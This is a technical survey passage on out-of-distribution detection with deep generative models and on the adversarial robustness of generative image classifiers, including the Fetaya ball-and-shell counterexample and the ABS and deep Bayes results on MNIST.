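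Le Lan and Dinh reply that even the slightest Gaussian noise makes the density positive everywhere, so the two distributions overlap. Zhang and colleagues themselves call their assumption untestable. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) proposes a generalised typicality test that checks whether a transformed image looks like white noise. The test worked well in the settings where likelihood had failed, and the paper concludes that those failures are not clear evidence of a miscalibrated model.

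If the models are to blame, different training might correct them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, train detectors on an extra collection of outliers as well as the ordinary data. The training loss takes the general form

loss = loss on ordinary data + λ × loss on outliers

where λ sets the weight of the second term. For a density model, this term can penalise high likelihoods on the outliers. They used the method to reduce the SVHN reversal, and report that detectors trained in this way also recognise kinds of anomaly that were not in the extra collection.

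Zhang and colleagues trained a PixelCNN++ to lower the probability of foreign images and found that it could still assign high likelihoods to ordinary ones. The network can therefore represent a better solution than the one plain likelihood training produces. But this correction may not extend to other kinds of foreign images. The flow that Kirichenko and colleagues trained to give faces low likelihoods still failed on house numbers.

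### High density in thin regions

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, doubt that poor fit is the explanation. In their tests, a flow trained on Fashion-MNIST gave its own samples notably lower likelihoods than MNIST digits, even though a model describes the distribution of its own samples perfectly. A likelihood threshold can therefore fail without any model error. But this does not fully answer Zhang and colleagues, because the flow's distribution may differ from that of real clothes where the digits lie.

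Kamkari and colleagues use local intrinsic dimension to explain how a region can have high density but negligible probability. An image's local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which it can vary while staying in the region where the model concentrates its probability. A textured photograph can vary in more ways than a smooth one. A region with few such directions is thin in all the others, so its volume is small.

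Their simplest example is a three-dimensional model that mixes two distant Gaussians. The Gaussian for the training data has a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and 0.0001 in the third. The Gaussian for the foreign data has a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in the other two, and produces one sample in a thousand. The density at the centre of a Gaussian is inversely proportional to the product of its standard deviations. Being thin in one more direction multiplies the density at the foreign centre by 10,000, and being rare divides it by about 1,000, so it is about ten times the density at the training centre.

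This also explains why the reversal is one-sided. If the foreign images varied in more directions than the training images, a high density around them would extend over a large volume, and the model would generate such images. The geometry does not explain why a model raises the density near house numbers. For that, Kamkari and colleagues rely on the finding that flows learn local pixel patterns that many kinds of images share.

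Their detector accepts an image only if both its likelihood and its estimated dimension are high. For a flow, they estimate the dimension by taking the matrix of derivatives of the map from z to the image and counting the singular values above a cut-off. Each singular value measures how far the image moves when z moves in one direction, so values near zero mark directions in which the model allows almost no variation. For a diffusion model, they add a little noise to the image many times and compute the score for each copy. These scores point back toward the region of high density, so the number of independent directions among them estimates how many directions allow almost no variation. Subtracting this number from the number of pixel values gives the estimated dimension. They set the cut-offs using only training images.

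The table compares this dual threshold with other scores by AUROC. Kamkari and colleagues computed all the flow scores on the same trained flows.

| Score | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST | SVHN vs CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, likelihood | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.073 | 0.987 |
| Flow, complexity correction | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.939 | 0.771 |
| Flow, likelihood ratio | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.666 | 0.302 |
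| Flow, dual threshold | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.951 | 0.987 |
| Diffusion, likelihood | 0.064 | 0.360 | 0.240 | 0.996 |
| Diffusion, dual threshold | 0.944 | 0.648 | 0.912 | 0.996 |

The likelihood ratio scored much lower here than the 0.93 that Ren and colleagues reported for PixelCNN++, so its success depends on the model. In the last column, where plain likelihood already works, the ratio and the complexity correction both made detection worse, but the dual threshold did not. Faces remained hard to detect with every score in the table. A normalized autoencoder, an energy-based model designed for detection, which sacrifices some image quality, reached 0.887 on them.

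The figures somewhat favour the dual threshold because they use the best pair of thresholds for each false-alarm rate, which allows more freedom than a single threshold does. In practice, a user would have to set both thresholds without having seen the foreign images.

### Recent scores and the missing adversary

Many different images can share the same likelihood, and even the same pair of likelihood and dimension. In the Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the point whose coordinates are all 1 lies at the typical distance of 55.4 from the origin, so its density is typical, but no random sample would look like it. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, for any score computed from the true density, some other distribution produces the same distribution of scores as the real data, so detection is no better than chance. In two dimensions, for example, each sample of a standard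 Gaussian can be moved along a circle centered on the origin until it lies on a diagonal line. The samples then look completely different, but their densities under the Gaussian are unchanged because their distances from the origin are the same.

Bomatter and colleagues use more of this information. They map a single image to noise with a continuous flow and test how well that noise fits its expected distribution. They found that foreign images produce noise that is highly atypical in ways the likelihood misses. Their test controls the false-alarm rate and, they report, does not favour simple images.

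Kim and Yoon keep the likelihood as the final score but first process the inputs to raise the entropy of foreign images, without retraining the model. They report better detection across ten pairs of datasets, including some where plain likelihood already worked well. A measure of similarity controls the processing, so that measure, not the density, presumably supplies some of the information about which images are foreign. Järve and colleagues train a diffusion model on the features of ResNet-18, a pretrained image classifier, and, like Ding and colleagues, do not model pixels directly.

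A score that detects images from other datasets may not detect adversarial perturbations. The main experiments of Nalisnick and colleagues and Ren and colleagues used only such images, and Kamkari and colleagues added generated images but no adversarial attacks. Bomatter and colleagues also tested synthetic perturbations, but an attacker might choose different changes.

Nobody chose the house-number images for their scores, but an attacker who knows the detector can search for an image that passes. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues implies that some foreign distributions would get ordinary scores even from a perfect model. It does not show that any images from those distributions lie within a few brightness levels of a real photograph.

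## How a small perturbation reverses the comparison and escapes detection

An attacker starts from a real photograph and may change it only slightly. To fool a generative classifier that rejects images whose overall likelihood p(x) is below a threshold, the attacker must make the image more likely under a wrong class than under the right one while keeping p(x) above the threshold. A small perturbation can greatly change the difference between two class log-likelihoods while barely affecting p(x). This can happen even if the model matches the true distribution exactly.

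### What the attacker has to change

With equal priors, the choice between two classes depends on the sign of the log-likelihood ratio

Λ(x) = log p(x|1) − log p(x|2)

A small perturbation δ changes Λ by about g·δ, where g is the gradient of Λ with respect to the pixel values. Within an L2 limit of ε, the largest possible change is ε times the length of g. Within an L-infinity limit of ε, it is ε times the sum of the absolute values of g's entries, because the attacker can move every pixel value by ε in whichever direction helps.

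These slopes can be small. A margin of 13.8 nats corresponds to 99.999% confidence among ten classes. On an image with 3,072 values, a perturbation within an L-infinity limit of 8/255 can cancel that margin if the entries of g average about 0.14 in absolute value. With a slope of that size, changing one pixel value from black to white would move the ratio by only 0.14 nats.

Terms shared by all classes cancel in Λ, as the volume term does in the flow of Ardizzone and colleagues. If each class has its own network, the cancellation is inexact, and an attacker can exploit the mismatch. Suppose a perturbation smooths away faint detail and shortens the image's code by about 1,000 bits under both models. If the savings differ by 2% between the models, Λ moves by 20 bits, or about 13.9 nats, which is enough to erase the 13.8-nat margin. The likelihood also rises, so a detector that flags images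 below a likelihood threshold doesn't catch the perturbation.

An attack can change the predicted class without lowering the image's likelihood much. If it doesn't lower the runner-up class's likelihood, log p(x) cannot fall by much more than the original margin, because p(x) includes the runner-up's contribution. For a margin of 20 bits, the fall is at most about 20 bits. The log-likelihood of an average CIFAR-10 image would have to fall by about 1,440 bits before the detector of Fetaya and colleagues rejected it.

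An attacker who knows the detector can also change Λ while leaving log p(x) unchanged to first order, because this constraint rules out only one of 3,072 independent directions. If the gradient of log p(x) is at an angle θ to g, the attacker can remove the component of g along that gradient and still change Λ at sin θ times the full rate, which is 71% at 45 degrees.

### A Gaussian example with an exact model

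This invented example uses exact probabilities. Two equally common classes of images follow Gaussian distributions that differ only along two directions, A and B.

| | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the class means | 1 | 0.01 |
| Standard deviation within each class | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Slope of the log-likelihood ratio | 4 | 400 |
| Contribution to the margin at a class mean | 2 nats | 2 nats |
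| Shift that cancels the total margin | 1 | 0.01 |

The class means are two standard deviations apart along both A and B, so the two directions separate the classes equally well. The slope is the difference between the means divided by the variance, so it is 100 times steeper along B.

At the mean of class 1, the margin is 4 nats and the classifier gives class 1 a probability of 0.98. A shift of 0.011 along B lowers the margin by 4.4 nats, so the classifier gives class 2 a probability of 0.60. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, this shift is far below the usual L2 limit of 0.5. Lowering the margin by the same amount along A would take a shift of more than 1.

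The perturbation is very hard to detect from the likelihood. The log-likelihood under the winning class is 2.0 nats lower than before, and log p(x) falls by 1.5 nats. If the image has 3,072 dimensions and the other 3,070 have the same Gaussian distribution in both classes, the log-density of ordinary images has a standard deviation of about 39 nats. Lowering every image's log-density by 1.5 nats would raise the rejection rate of a detector set to reject 5% of ordinary images to only about 5.4%.

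The classifier in this example uses the exact class densities, so its failure shows that a correct density does not imply robustness. It uses B because B carries information about the class, which raises accuracy from 84% with A alone to 92% with both directions. But under perturbations of L2 size 0.02, its accuracy falls to 8%, while a classifier that ignores B keeps 83%. *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (2019) proves a similar result for a family of Gaussian models, where comparing the true densities gives an error rate close to one half under attack, but a classifier that first projects the input onto suitable directions stays robust.

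*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) analyses the general case of two Gaussians with opposite means and the same covariance matrix, and attributes the vulnerability to a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. The likelihood uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a change in standard deviations along each direction, while the attacker's limit is set in units of brightness. A shift of 0.01 along B is two standard deviations but a tiny change in brightness. For a given total variance, an attacker can cause the least extra loss when every direction has the same variance.

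The same paper shows that training against such attacks makes the model learn a larger variance along fragile directions than the data have. In the example above, a model that used a standard deviation of 0.05 along B instead of 0.005 would have a slope of 4 in that direction instead of 400. This would lower the log-likelihood by about 1.8 nats per image, so training on likelihood alone pushes the model back toward the smaller standard deviation, which makes it fragile.

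Whether the exact classifier makes an error here depends on what counts as the true class. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that adversarial examples cannot exist if the ideal classifier defines the correct label and the data fill the whole space. By that standard, the shifted image is more likely to belong to class 2. For photographs, the true class is usually what a person sees, and a person would probably miss a change of 0.011. The example applies to images only if they contain patterns like B, which predict the class but people do not use.

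### When the ideal classifier is robust

*A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples* (Richardson and Weiss, 2020) derives conditions under which a classifier that knows the true class distributions is robust. An attack counts as successful if it changes the prediction. If both classes are Gaussian, in any number of dimensions, with the same small variance in every direction, almost every point's distance from the decision boundary is about half the distance between the class means.

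The opposite happens if one class has almost no variance in a direction where the other class varies. Almost every point of the narrow class is then very close to the boundary, even if the two means coincide. Suppose both classes are centred on 0 and differ only in their standard deviations along one direction, which are 0.001 and 1. A point at the centre is 1,000 times as likely under the narrow class, but a shift of 0.004 along that direction is enough to make the wide class more likely. Since such a pair of classes can exist in two dimensions, Richardson and Weiss conclude that high dimension is neither necessary nor sufficient for vulnerability.

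They tested this on images whose true distribution they knew. For 12 classification tasks on faces and three on digits, they fitted a mixture of Gaussians to each class and sampled new, slightly blurry images from the mixtures. The ideal classifier for these samples compares how likely an image is under each mixture. When all the Gaussians had the same small variance outside their main directions, fooling the ideal male/female classifier took an average L2 change of 3.3, which visibly altered the face. Adding one broad Gaussian to each class reduced this to 0.9, and the altered faces looked almost identical to the originals.

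Richardson and Weiss then trained convolutional networks on the 15 symmetric tasks, where the ideal classifier is robust. Every network was accurate but easy to fool. For smiling faces, the average change needed to fool the network was 0.86, compared with 3.14 for the ideal classifier. Training on up to a million images made no significant difference. On the same data, the average change was 2.23 for a support vector machine with a radial kernel, an older method that classifies by similarity to training examples, so a fairly robust classifier could be learned.

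Fragility can therefore come from the data or from how the classifier learns. The networks trained in these experiments were discriminative, so the results don't show whether a generative model would have learned the robust solution. When the ideal classifier is robust, a generative model that fits the true distribution well might seem guaranteed to be robust too.

### A nearly perfect model that fails

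Fetaya and colleagues constructed a counterexample in which the ideal classifier is robust and the model is almost exactly right, but an attacker can change the model's prediction for nearly half the data.

Let U(a, b) be the uniform distribution over all points in d dimensions whose distance from the origin is between a and b. The two classes are equally common, and their true distributions are

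p(x|0) = λ₁ U(0, 1) + (1 − λ₁) U(1, 1 + Δ)

p(x|1) = λ₂ U(0, 1) + (1 − λ₂) U(2, 3)

Both λ₁ and λ₂ are small, and λ₂ is much smaller than λ₁. Almost all of class 0 is in a thin shell just outside the unit ball, and almost all of class 1 is in a distant shell. A few points of each class are inside the ball, most of them from class 0. The model q is exact for class 1, but spreads class 0 evenly over the ball and the thin shell:

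q(x|0) = U(0, 1 + Δ)

q(x|1) = p(x|1)

Let V = (1 + Δ)^d, the factor by which the volume of the unit ball grows when its radius increases by Δ. Inside the unit ball, Bayes' rule gives

p(0|x) = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂)

q(0|x) = 1 / (1 + λ₂V)

If λ₁ is much larger than λ₂, the true probability of class 0 is close to 1. If λ₂V is also large, the model gives class 0 a probability close to 0, because it spreads that class over a volume V times larger. Only class 0 has any density in the thin shell, so the model and the true distribution both give it a probability of 1 there.

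The distributions p(x|0) and q(x|0) are each uniform within the ball and within the thin shell, so they differ only in how they divide the probability between these regions. The true distribution puts a share λ₁ in the ball, and the model puts 1/V there. For class 0, the Kullback–Leibler divergences in the two directions, which measure how far p and q differ, are

KL(q‖p) = (1/V) log(1/(λ₁V)) + (1 − 1/V) log((1 − 1/V)/(1 − λ₁)) ≤ −log(1 − λ₁)

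KL(p‖q) = λ₁ log(λ₁V) + (1 − λ₁) log((1 − λ₁)/(1 − 1/V)) ≤ λ₁ d log(1 + Δ)

Both bounds require λ₁ to be larger than 1/V. The first term of KL(q‖p) is then negative, and the second is at most −log(1 − λ₁). In KL(p‖q), the second term is negative and the first is at most λ₁ log V, which equals λ₁ d log(1 + Δ). The model is exact for class 1, so the divergences between the joint distributions of x and y are half of these. Maximum likelihood training minimises KL(p‖q). (Fetaya and colleagues give the wrong direction in one passage and the right one in another.)

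### The construction in 3,072 dimensions

A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072. With Δ = 0.05, λ₁ = 0.00001 and λ₂ = 0.00000001, V is about 10^65.

For a point in the unit ball, the true probability of class 0 is 99.9%, while the model gives class 0 a probability of about 10^(−57). The bound on KL(q‖p) is 0.00001 nats, and the bound on KL(p‖q) is 0.0015 nats. The model's penalty is about 138 nats for each class 0 point in the ball, but only about one data point in 200,000 is such a point, so a training set of 50,000 points would probably contain none. The model's accuracy on clean data is 99.9995%, compared with 99.9999995% for the ideal classifier.

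To attack a point in the thin shell, the attacker moves it straight toward the origin, by at most 0.05, until it is just inside the unit ball. The prediction changes from class 0 to class 1 with near certainty, though the ideal classifier still assigns the point to class 0. The model's log-likelihood rises by about 131 nats (190 bits), so a detector that rejects points below a likelihood threshold cannot reject the altered point if it accepts the original.

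The thin shell holds (1 − λ₁)/2 of all data, or 49.9995%. Fetaya and colleagues give the probability as about 0.5 in their main text, but in their formal proposition they claim only that it is greater than 1/3, which is a safe lower bound for the same construction.

The undetectable mistakes in this example occupy little volume, as the argument for detection requires. The unit ball makes up only about 10^(−65) of the volume over which the model spreads class 0. But in 3,072 dimensions, increasing a ball's radius by 5% multiplies its volume by 10^65, so a small perturbation can move almost every point of the class into a tiny region.

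### The seven conditions

The proposition holds for any divergence limit ε, confidence level 1 − δ and step size Δ. If the dimension is high enough, there is a distribution p and a model q for which both divergences are below ε. With probability greater than 1/3, a point x drawn from p has an altered version x̄ that meets the first five conditions below. The last two conditions concern the distribution itself.

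1. The model classifies x correctly, and both the model and the true distribution give that class a probability of at least 1 − δ.
2. The model's prediction changes between x and x̄, but the true class does not.
3. The model gives the true class of x̄ a probability below δ, although its actual probability is above 1 − δ.
4. The distance between x and x̄ is less than Δ.
5. The model's density at x̄ is at least the median density.
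6. For Δ below 1, the probability inside any ball of radius Δ can be as small as desired.
7. The total variation of the distribution can be as small as desired.

The formulas printed for conditions 2 and 3 contain slips, so the versions above follow the explanations that accompany them.

For the first five conditions, Fetaya and colleagues set λ₂ = λ₁δ/(1 − δ), which makes the ideal classifier confident enough inside the ball. The remaining requirements then reduce, for small ε and δ, to

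((1 − δ)/δ)² / V < λ₁ < ε / (d log(1 + Δ))

The left side shrinks exponentially as d grows, while the right side shrinks only in proportion to 1/d, so a suitable λ₁ exists once d is large enough. For ε = 0.002, δ = 0.001 and Δ = 0.05, about 480 dimensions are enough, fewer than the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit.

Condition 6 rules out the trivial case in which the whole distribution lies within the attacker's reach. It holds because the fraction of each region that a ball of radius Δ covers approaches zero as d grows.

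Condition 7 is meant to exclude pathological cases, such as errors scattered densely among correct points. Its one-sentence proof relies on the surface area of spheres shrinking in high dimensions. But the density inside a ball grows as its volume shrinks. For the uniform distribution on the unit ball, density times surface area equals the dimension d, so total variation in the usual sense grows with d. The claim appears to be wrong, but the attack doesn't depend on it, and balls and shells are not pathological cases.

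Condition 5 is also weaker than "undetectable" suggests. The density inside the unit ball is higher than anywhere else, and almost no data fall there, so a detector that also rejected unusually high likelihoods, like the typicality test, could catch the attack. A small change to the example would prevent this detection. Suppose half of class 1 filled a separate, distant ball of radius 1.006. With the numbers above, the density there would equal the density inside the unit ball, so the altered points would have the same likelihood as a quarter of all ordinary data.

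### What the theorem rules out

The theorem shows that a model's closeness to the true distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence in either direction, does not guarantee robustness or detection of perturbed inputs. Better likelihoods alone therefore cannot guarantee either, even when the ideal classifier is robust.

A guarantee needs a further assumption, such as a limit on how steeply the log-likelihood ratio can change. If its slope never exceeds L near an image with margin m, no perturbation of L2 size below m/L can reverse the decision. The ratio in the ball-and-shell model jumps at the surface of the ball, so no such limit exists there. Some diffusion classifiers have certificates based on smoothness. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) proves that idealised Bayesian discriminative models have no adversarial examples if the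 classifier is continuous and other strong assumptions hold.

The theorem does not show that training would produce the faulty model. Fetaya and colleagues chose q by hand, and a network trained on the same data might learn something else. Likelihood training would do little to prevent the error, though, because the error adds less than 0.002 nats to the average loss.

The example also doesn't show that photographs have this geometry. Its step of 0.05 is a plausible size, since it is about 5% of a typical point's distance from the centre, and an L2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 is about 4% of an image's typical distance from the mean image. But photographs would also need a region that is close to nearly every image of a class, contains hardly any real images, and is where the model prefers the wrong class. Fetaya and colleagues ask whether such vulnerability comes from the model or from the data.

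### Adversarial spheres

The ball-and-shell example was partly a response to *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), whose workshop version was titled *Adversarial Spheres*. Gilmer and colleagues studied two classes spread uniformly over concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it with projected gradient descent, moving the point back to its own sphere after every step. The altered point therefore kept its true class and its true density.

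The attack still found errors. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was 0.18 away on average, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that this follows from geometry once a classifier makes any errors at all. If it is right on a share p of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

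Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the p-quantile of a standard Gaussian. The errors are farthest from typical points if they all lie in a single cap around one pole. But each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of only 1/√n, so nearly all points lie close to the equator, and even a small cap extends almost that far. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% limits the average distance to about 0.10. At one error in ten million, the limit is still only about 0.23.

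Experiments with a simpler network showed how such rare errors arise. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid described by 500 coefficients, all of which must lie between 0.59 and 1 for perfect accuracy. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 20 million test points, even though well over half of its coefficients were outside this range, because the wrong coefficients average out for a typical point. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network from a perfect solution and continued training, the average loss fell but the worst-case loss rose, and the attack soon found errors again. With unlimited training data and an ordinary initialization, the same network reached a perfect solution.

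The bound of Gilmer and colleagues applies to every imperfect classifier of the spheres, whereas Fetaya and colleagues describe one particular generative model. The spheres also don't settle whether a generative model could detect the attack, because the model's density can change even when the true density does not. And because the two spheres do not overlap, a model that assigns any density to the wrong class on either sphere has an infinite KL(q‖p). The spheres therefore cannot be used to study what happens when both divergences are small, so Fetaya and colleagues placed a few points of both classes inside the unit ball.

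### Whether image data has this geometry

Gilmer and colleagues found that their bound does not carry over to MNIST. On a sphere, all directions have the same variance, but digits vary much more along a few directions than along the rest. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors from the region past a cutoff along the direction with the most variance. This set contained 1% of the digits and was 6.59 away from a digit on average. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away. The geometry of the digits allows much more robustness than the network achieved at a similar error rate.

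A cut along a low-variance direction gave the opposite result. The set it defined contained only one digit in 10,000, but the average distance to it was 0.084. MNIST therefore has directions like B in the Gaussian example, along which a small step leads to a region with almost no data. This does not show that such directions distinguish the classes, or that a trained model relies on them.

Later studies estimated how much robustness the geometry of image data allows. The limit depends on concentration of measure, the tendency in some distributions for any region with a modest share of the probability to be close to almost everything else. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated concentration from samples and concluded that it is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. For CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, the best set of errors found with that method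 left 18.1% of images open to attack. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) lowered the figure to 6.3%, so in principle a classifier with a small error rate could have a robust accuracy above 93.7%. The estimate assumes that the classifier labels every image outside the set of errors correctly, and such a classifier may not be learnable.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, studied images with known structure, produced by generators that turn Gaussian codes into images of a given class. If a small change to the code produces only a small change to the image, a limit on the attacker's pixel changes corresponds to a distance between codes, and the geometry of the Gaussian limits the robustness of every imperfect classifier. For example,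 if the attacker can move the code by one standard deviation, a classifier with 5% error on clean images has at least about 26% error under attack. On generated versions of MNIST and ImageNet, they found a large gap between the theoretical limits and the robustness that the best robust classifiers achieved.

These estimates count errors without considering which images are hard to label, and *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that a realistic limit on robustness must take labels into account. Still, the estimates give little reason to think that the geometry of photographs makes fragile classifiers unavoidable. If generative classifiers fail on photographs, the more likely causes are errors in the learned densities and patterns that predict the class but vary very little. Distinguishing between these causes requires attacks on trained models.

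## Robustness on handwritten digits and its limits

MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, is where generative classifiers came closest to the robustness their designers hoped for. Two classifiers built from variational autoencoders resisted attacks that defeated ordinary networks. Stronger attacks later overturned one of these results and cast some doubt on the other.

### One autoencoder per digit

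Schott and colleagues' classifier, Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), consists of ten variational autoencoders, each trained on images of one digit. Each autoencoder encodes an image as only eight numbers. To classify an image, ABS measures how well each decoder can reproduce it.

A variational autoencoder normally gets the code from its encoder. Schott and colleagues use the encoders only during training, because an encoder is itself a neural network that a small perturbation can mislead. At test time, ABS searches for the best code instead. For each digit, it tries 8,000 random codes, keeps the best one and improves it with 50 steps of gradient descent. The score for class c is

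ℓ_c(x) = max over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / 2σ² − KL(z) ] + constant

Here G_c(z) is the image that decoder c produces from code z, and σ is the assumed standard deviation of each pixel around its value in that image. KL(z) is the usual penalty for codes far from the centre of the prior. The score is an evidence lower bound computed at the single best code instead of averaged over codes.

ABS then turns the scores into class probabilities:

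p(y|x) = (e^(αℓ_y) + η) / Σ_c (e^(αℓ_c) + η)

With η = 0, this is an ordinary softmax, which can give a confident label even to an image that fits every class badly. A small positive η prevents this. Suppose e^(αℓ) is 80η for the best class and negligible for the other nine. The best class then gets a probability of 81/90, or 0.9. If e^(αℓ) for the best class drops to η, its probability falls to 2/11, or about 0.18, and it approaches 0.1, the same as for every other class, as the fit worsens further. Schott and colleagues chose η so that the median confidence on clean test digits was 0.9.

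This works like a gradual version of a likelihood threshold detector. To test it, Schott and colleagues started from random noise and changed the image until a classifier assigned 90% probability to a chosen digit. An ordinary network and an adversarially trained one both assigned that probability to unrecognisable images, but ABS did not give such confident predictions far from the training data. Because η is the same for every class, it never changes which class scores highest, so it does not affect the robustness figures below.

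### A robustness bound from squared pixel distance

The first term of the score is a squared distance between images. A perturbation of L2 size ε changes an image's distance to any fixed image by at most ε, which limits how much each score can change.

Take an image x of class y, and let r be its distance from its best reconstruction, G_y(z*). After the attacker has added a perturbation δ of size ε, the code z* is still available, and its picture is at most r + ε away. A better code may exist, but that could only raise the score. Therefore

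ℓ_y(x + δ) ≥ −(r + ε)² / 2σ² − KL(z*) + constant

For a wrong class c, let d be the distance from x to the closest picture that decoder c can produce from any code. After the perturbation, that distance is at least d − ε. The penalty is smallest for the code at the origin, so as long as ε is less than d,

ℓ_c(x + δ) ≤ −(d − ε)² / 2σ² − KL(0) + constant

The label cannot change to c while the first bound exceeds the second. Setting them equal and solving for ε gives

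ε = (d − r)/2 − σ² (KL(z*) − KL(0)) / (d + r)

The guaranteed safe distance is the smallest such value over all wrong classes, or zero if that value is negative. For example, suppose r is 2, d is 5 and σ is 0.5. The difference between the two penalties is half the squared length of z*. For a random code of eight numbers, this difference averages 4. Using that average, the safe distance is 1.5 − 0.14, or 1.36.

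The safe distance thus depends mostly on how much closer the image is to pictures of its own class than to those of any other class. A smaller σ makes the scores change faster but increases the margin between them by the same factor. ABS uses the same σ for every pixel, so its noise model cannot create a steep, fragile direction like B in the earlier Gaussian example.

Schott and colleagues report an average guarantee of 0.690 for the MNIST test images, compared with 0.48 in earlier work that used adversarial training. For L-infinity perturbations, where they compute the bound numerically, the median guarantee is 0.06. However, the final formula they print for the L2 bound differs from the one above and does not follow from their own two inequalities. The bound also requires the true value of d, and if the search misses a closer picture, the guarantee comes out too large. Schott and colleagues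 consider this unlikely because the search covers only eight dimensions.

### ABS against adversarial training

The main competitor was a network that Madry and colleagues trained to withstand L-infinity changes of up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. It is the best-known example of adversarial training, in which the training data include adversarially perturbed images.

Schott and colleagues also tested a variant called Binary ABS, which first rounds every pixel to black or white and then multiplies each class score by a factor close to 1. A binary version of an ordinary network uses the same rounding. The nearest-neighbour classifier gives an image the label of the most similar training image.

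The table shows results for L2, L-infinity and L0 perturbations, where L0 size is the number of changed pixels. Each cell gives the median size of the smallest successful perturbation found, followed by robust accuracy at the limit in the column heading.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | L0, limit 12 | L2, limit 1.5 | L-infinity, limit 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 9 / 19% | 1.1 / 8% | 0.08 / 0% |
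| Binary network | 98.5% | 11 / 38% | 0.9 / 3% | 0.34 / 64% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 10 / 34% | 1.5 / 53% | 0.19 / 22% |
| Madry and colleagues | 98.8% | 4 / 0% | 1.4 / 35% | 0.34 / 88% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 22 / 78% | 2.3 / 80% | 0.23 / 8% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 36 / 82% | 1.3 / 39% | 0.44 / 77% |

ABS was by far the most robust to L2 perturbations. A perturbation with an L2 size of 1.5 is slightly larger than one that turns two pixels from black to white. Both versions of ABS also did well when the attacker could change only a few pixels. The adversarially trained network did worse than an undefended one in that test.

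Against L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3, the adversarially trained network had the highest robust accuracy, 88% compared with 77% for Binary ABS. Schott and colleagues attribute this to the choice of limit, since Madry and colleagues had trained their network for exactly 0.3. A limit of 0.35 would have favoured Binary ABS, which also had the larger median L-infinity perturbation size. The choice of limit does not explain the weaker result of plain ABS, which had a robust accuracy of only 8% and a smaller median than the adversarially trained network. Binary ABS did slightly worse than that network on median L2 perturbation size, so neither version of ABS outperformed it on all three measures.

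The perturbations that fooled ABS usually produced digits that looked partway between the original class and the class ABS predicted. Those that fooled the adversarially trained network were visible but made little sense to a person.

All these figures depend on the attacks that Schott and colleagues tried. They acknowledge that ABS may have had an unfair advantage, because its search for codes makes it hard to compute how each pixel affects its scores. They therefore included attacks that estimate these effects numerically, attacks that use only the predicted label, and one designed for ABS. Even so, a better attack can lower such figures greatly. Madry and colleagues had reported a median L2 size above 5 for their network, and a single label-only attack reduced it to 1.4. For ABS, the median of 2.3 is more than three times the average guarantee, so the guarantee does not rule out attacks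 that succeed with much smaller changes.

### Deep Bayes

Li and colleagues built a faster family of classifiers called deep Bayes. For each class, an encoder that knows the proposed label suggests ten codes, and the classifier uses them to estimate the joint probability of the image and the label:

p(x, y) ≈ average over z of p(x, z, y) / q(z|x, y)

Dividing by q(z|x, y), the encoder's probability for the code, corrects for drawing codes from the encoder instead of the prior. This method needs far less computation than ABS, but the bound for ABS does not apply to it. A perturbation that makes the encoder produce poor codes can make a class's score inaccurate even if a good code still exists.

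Li and colleagues compared seven ways of connecting image, code and label, four of which are generative. The generative models differ in whether the code depends on the label or the label on the code. They also differ in whether the decoder receives the label directly or has to get all class information from the code, which Li and colleagues call a bottleneck. The table shows their robust accuracy under two white-box attacks, projected gradient descent (PGD) and a variant with momentum. The photographs are the airplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10.

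| Model | Joint probability p(x, z, y) | MNIST, limit 0.3: PGD / momentum | Photographs, limit 0.1: PGD / momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFY | p(y) p(z\|y) p(x\|z,y) | 5.5% / 6.7% | 25.8% / 16.5% |
| GFZ | p(z) p(y\|z) p(x\|z,y) | 7.7% / 9.0% | 21.8% / 15.2% |
| GBY | p(y) p(z\|y) p(x\|z) | 8.9% / 1.5% | 25.2% / 14.4% |
| GBZ | p(z) p(y\|z) p(x\|z) | 30.8% / 5.0% | 65.6% / 37.6% |

ABS has the same structure as GFY. The other three models were discriminative, and Li and colleagues also included a Bayesian neural network, which makes random changes to the network and averages the results. The generative models were generally more robust than all of these, and fooling them took larger perturbations. But their robust accuracy on digits was still low. At the same limit of 0.3, the adversarially trained network was 88% accurate in Schott and colleagues' tests.

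The model that did best overall, GBZ, is also the one closest to a discriminative classifier. Its decoder produces the same picture from a given code whatever the label, so Bayes' rule gives

p(y|x) = ∫ p(y|z) p(z|x) dz

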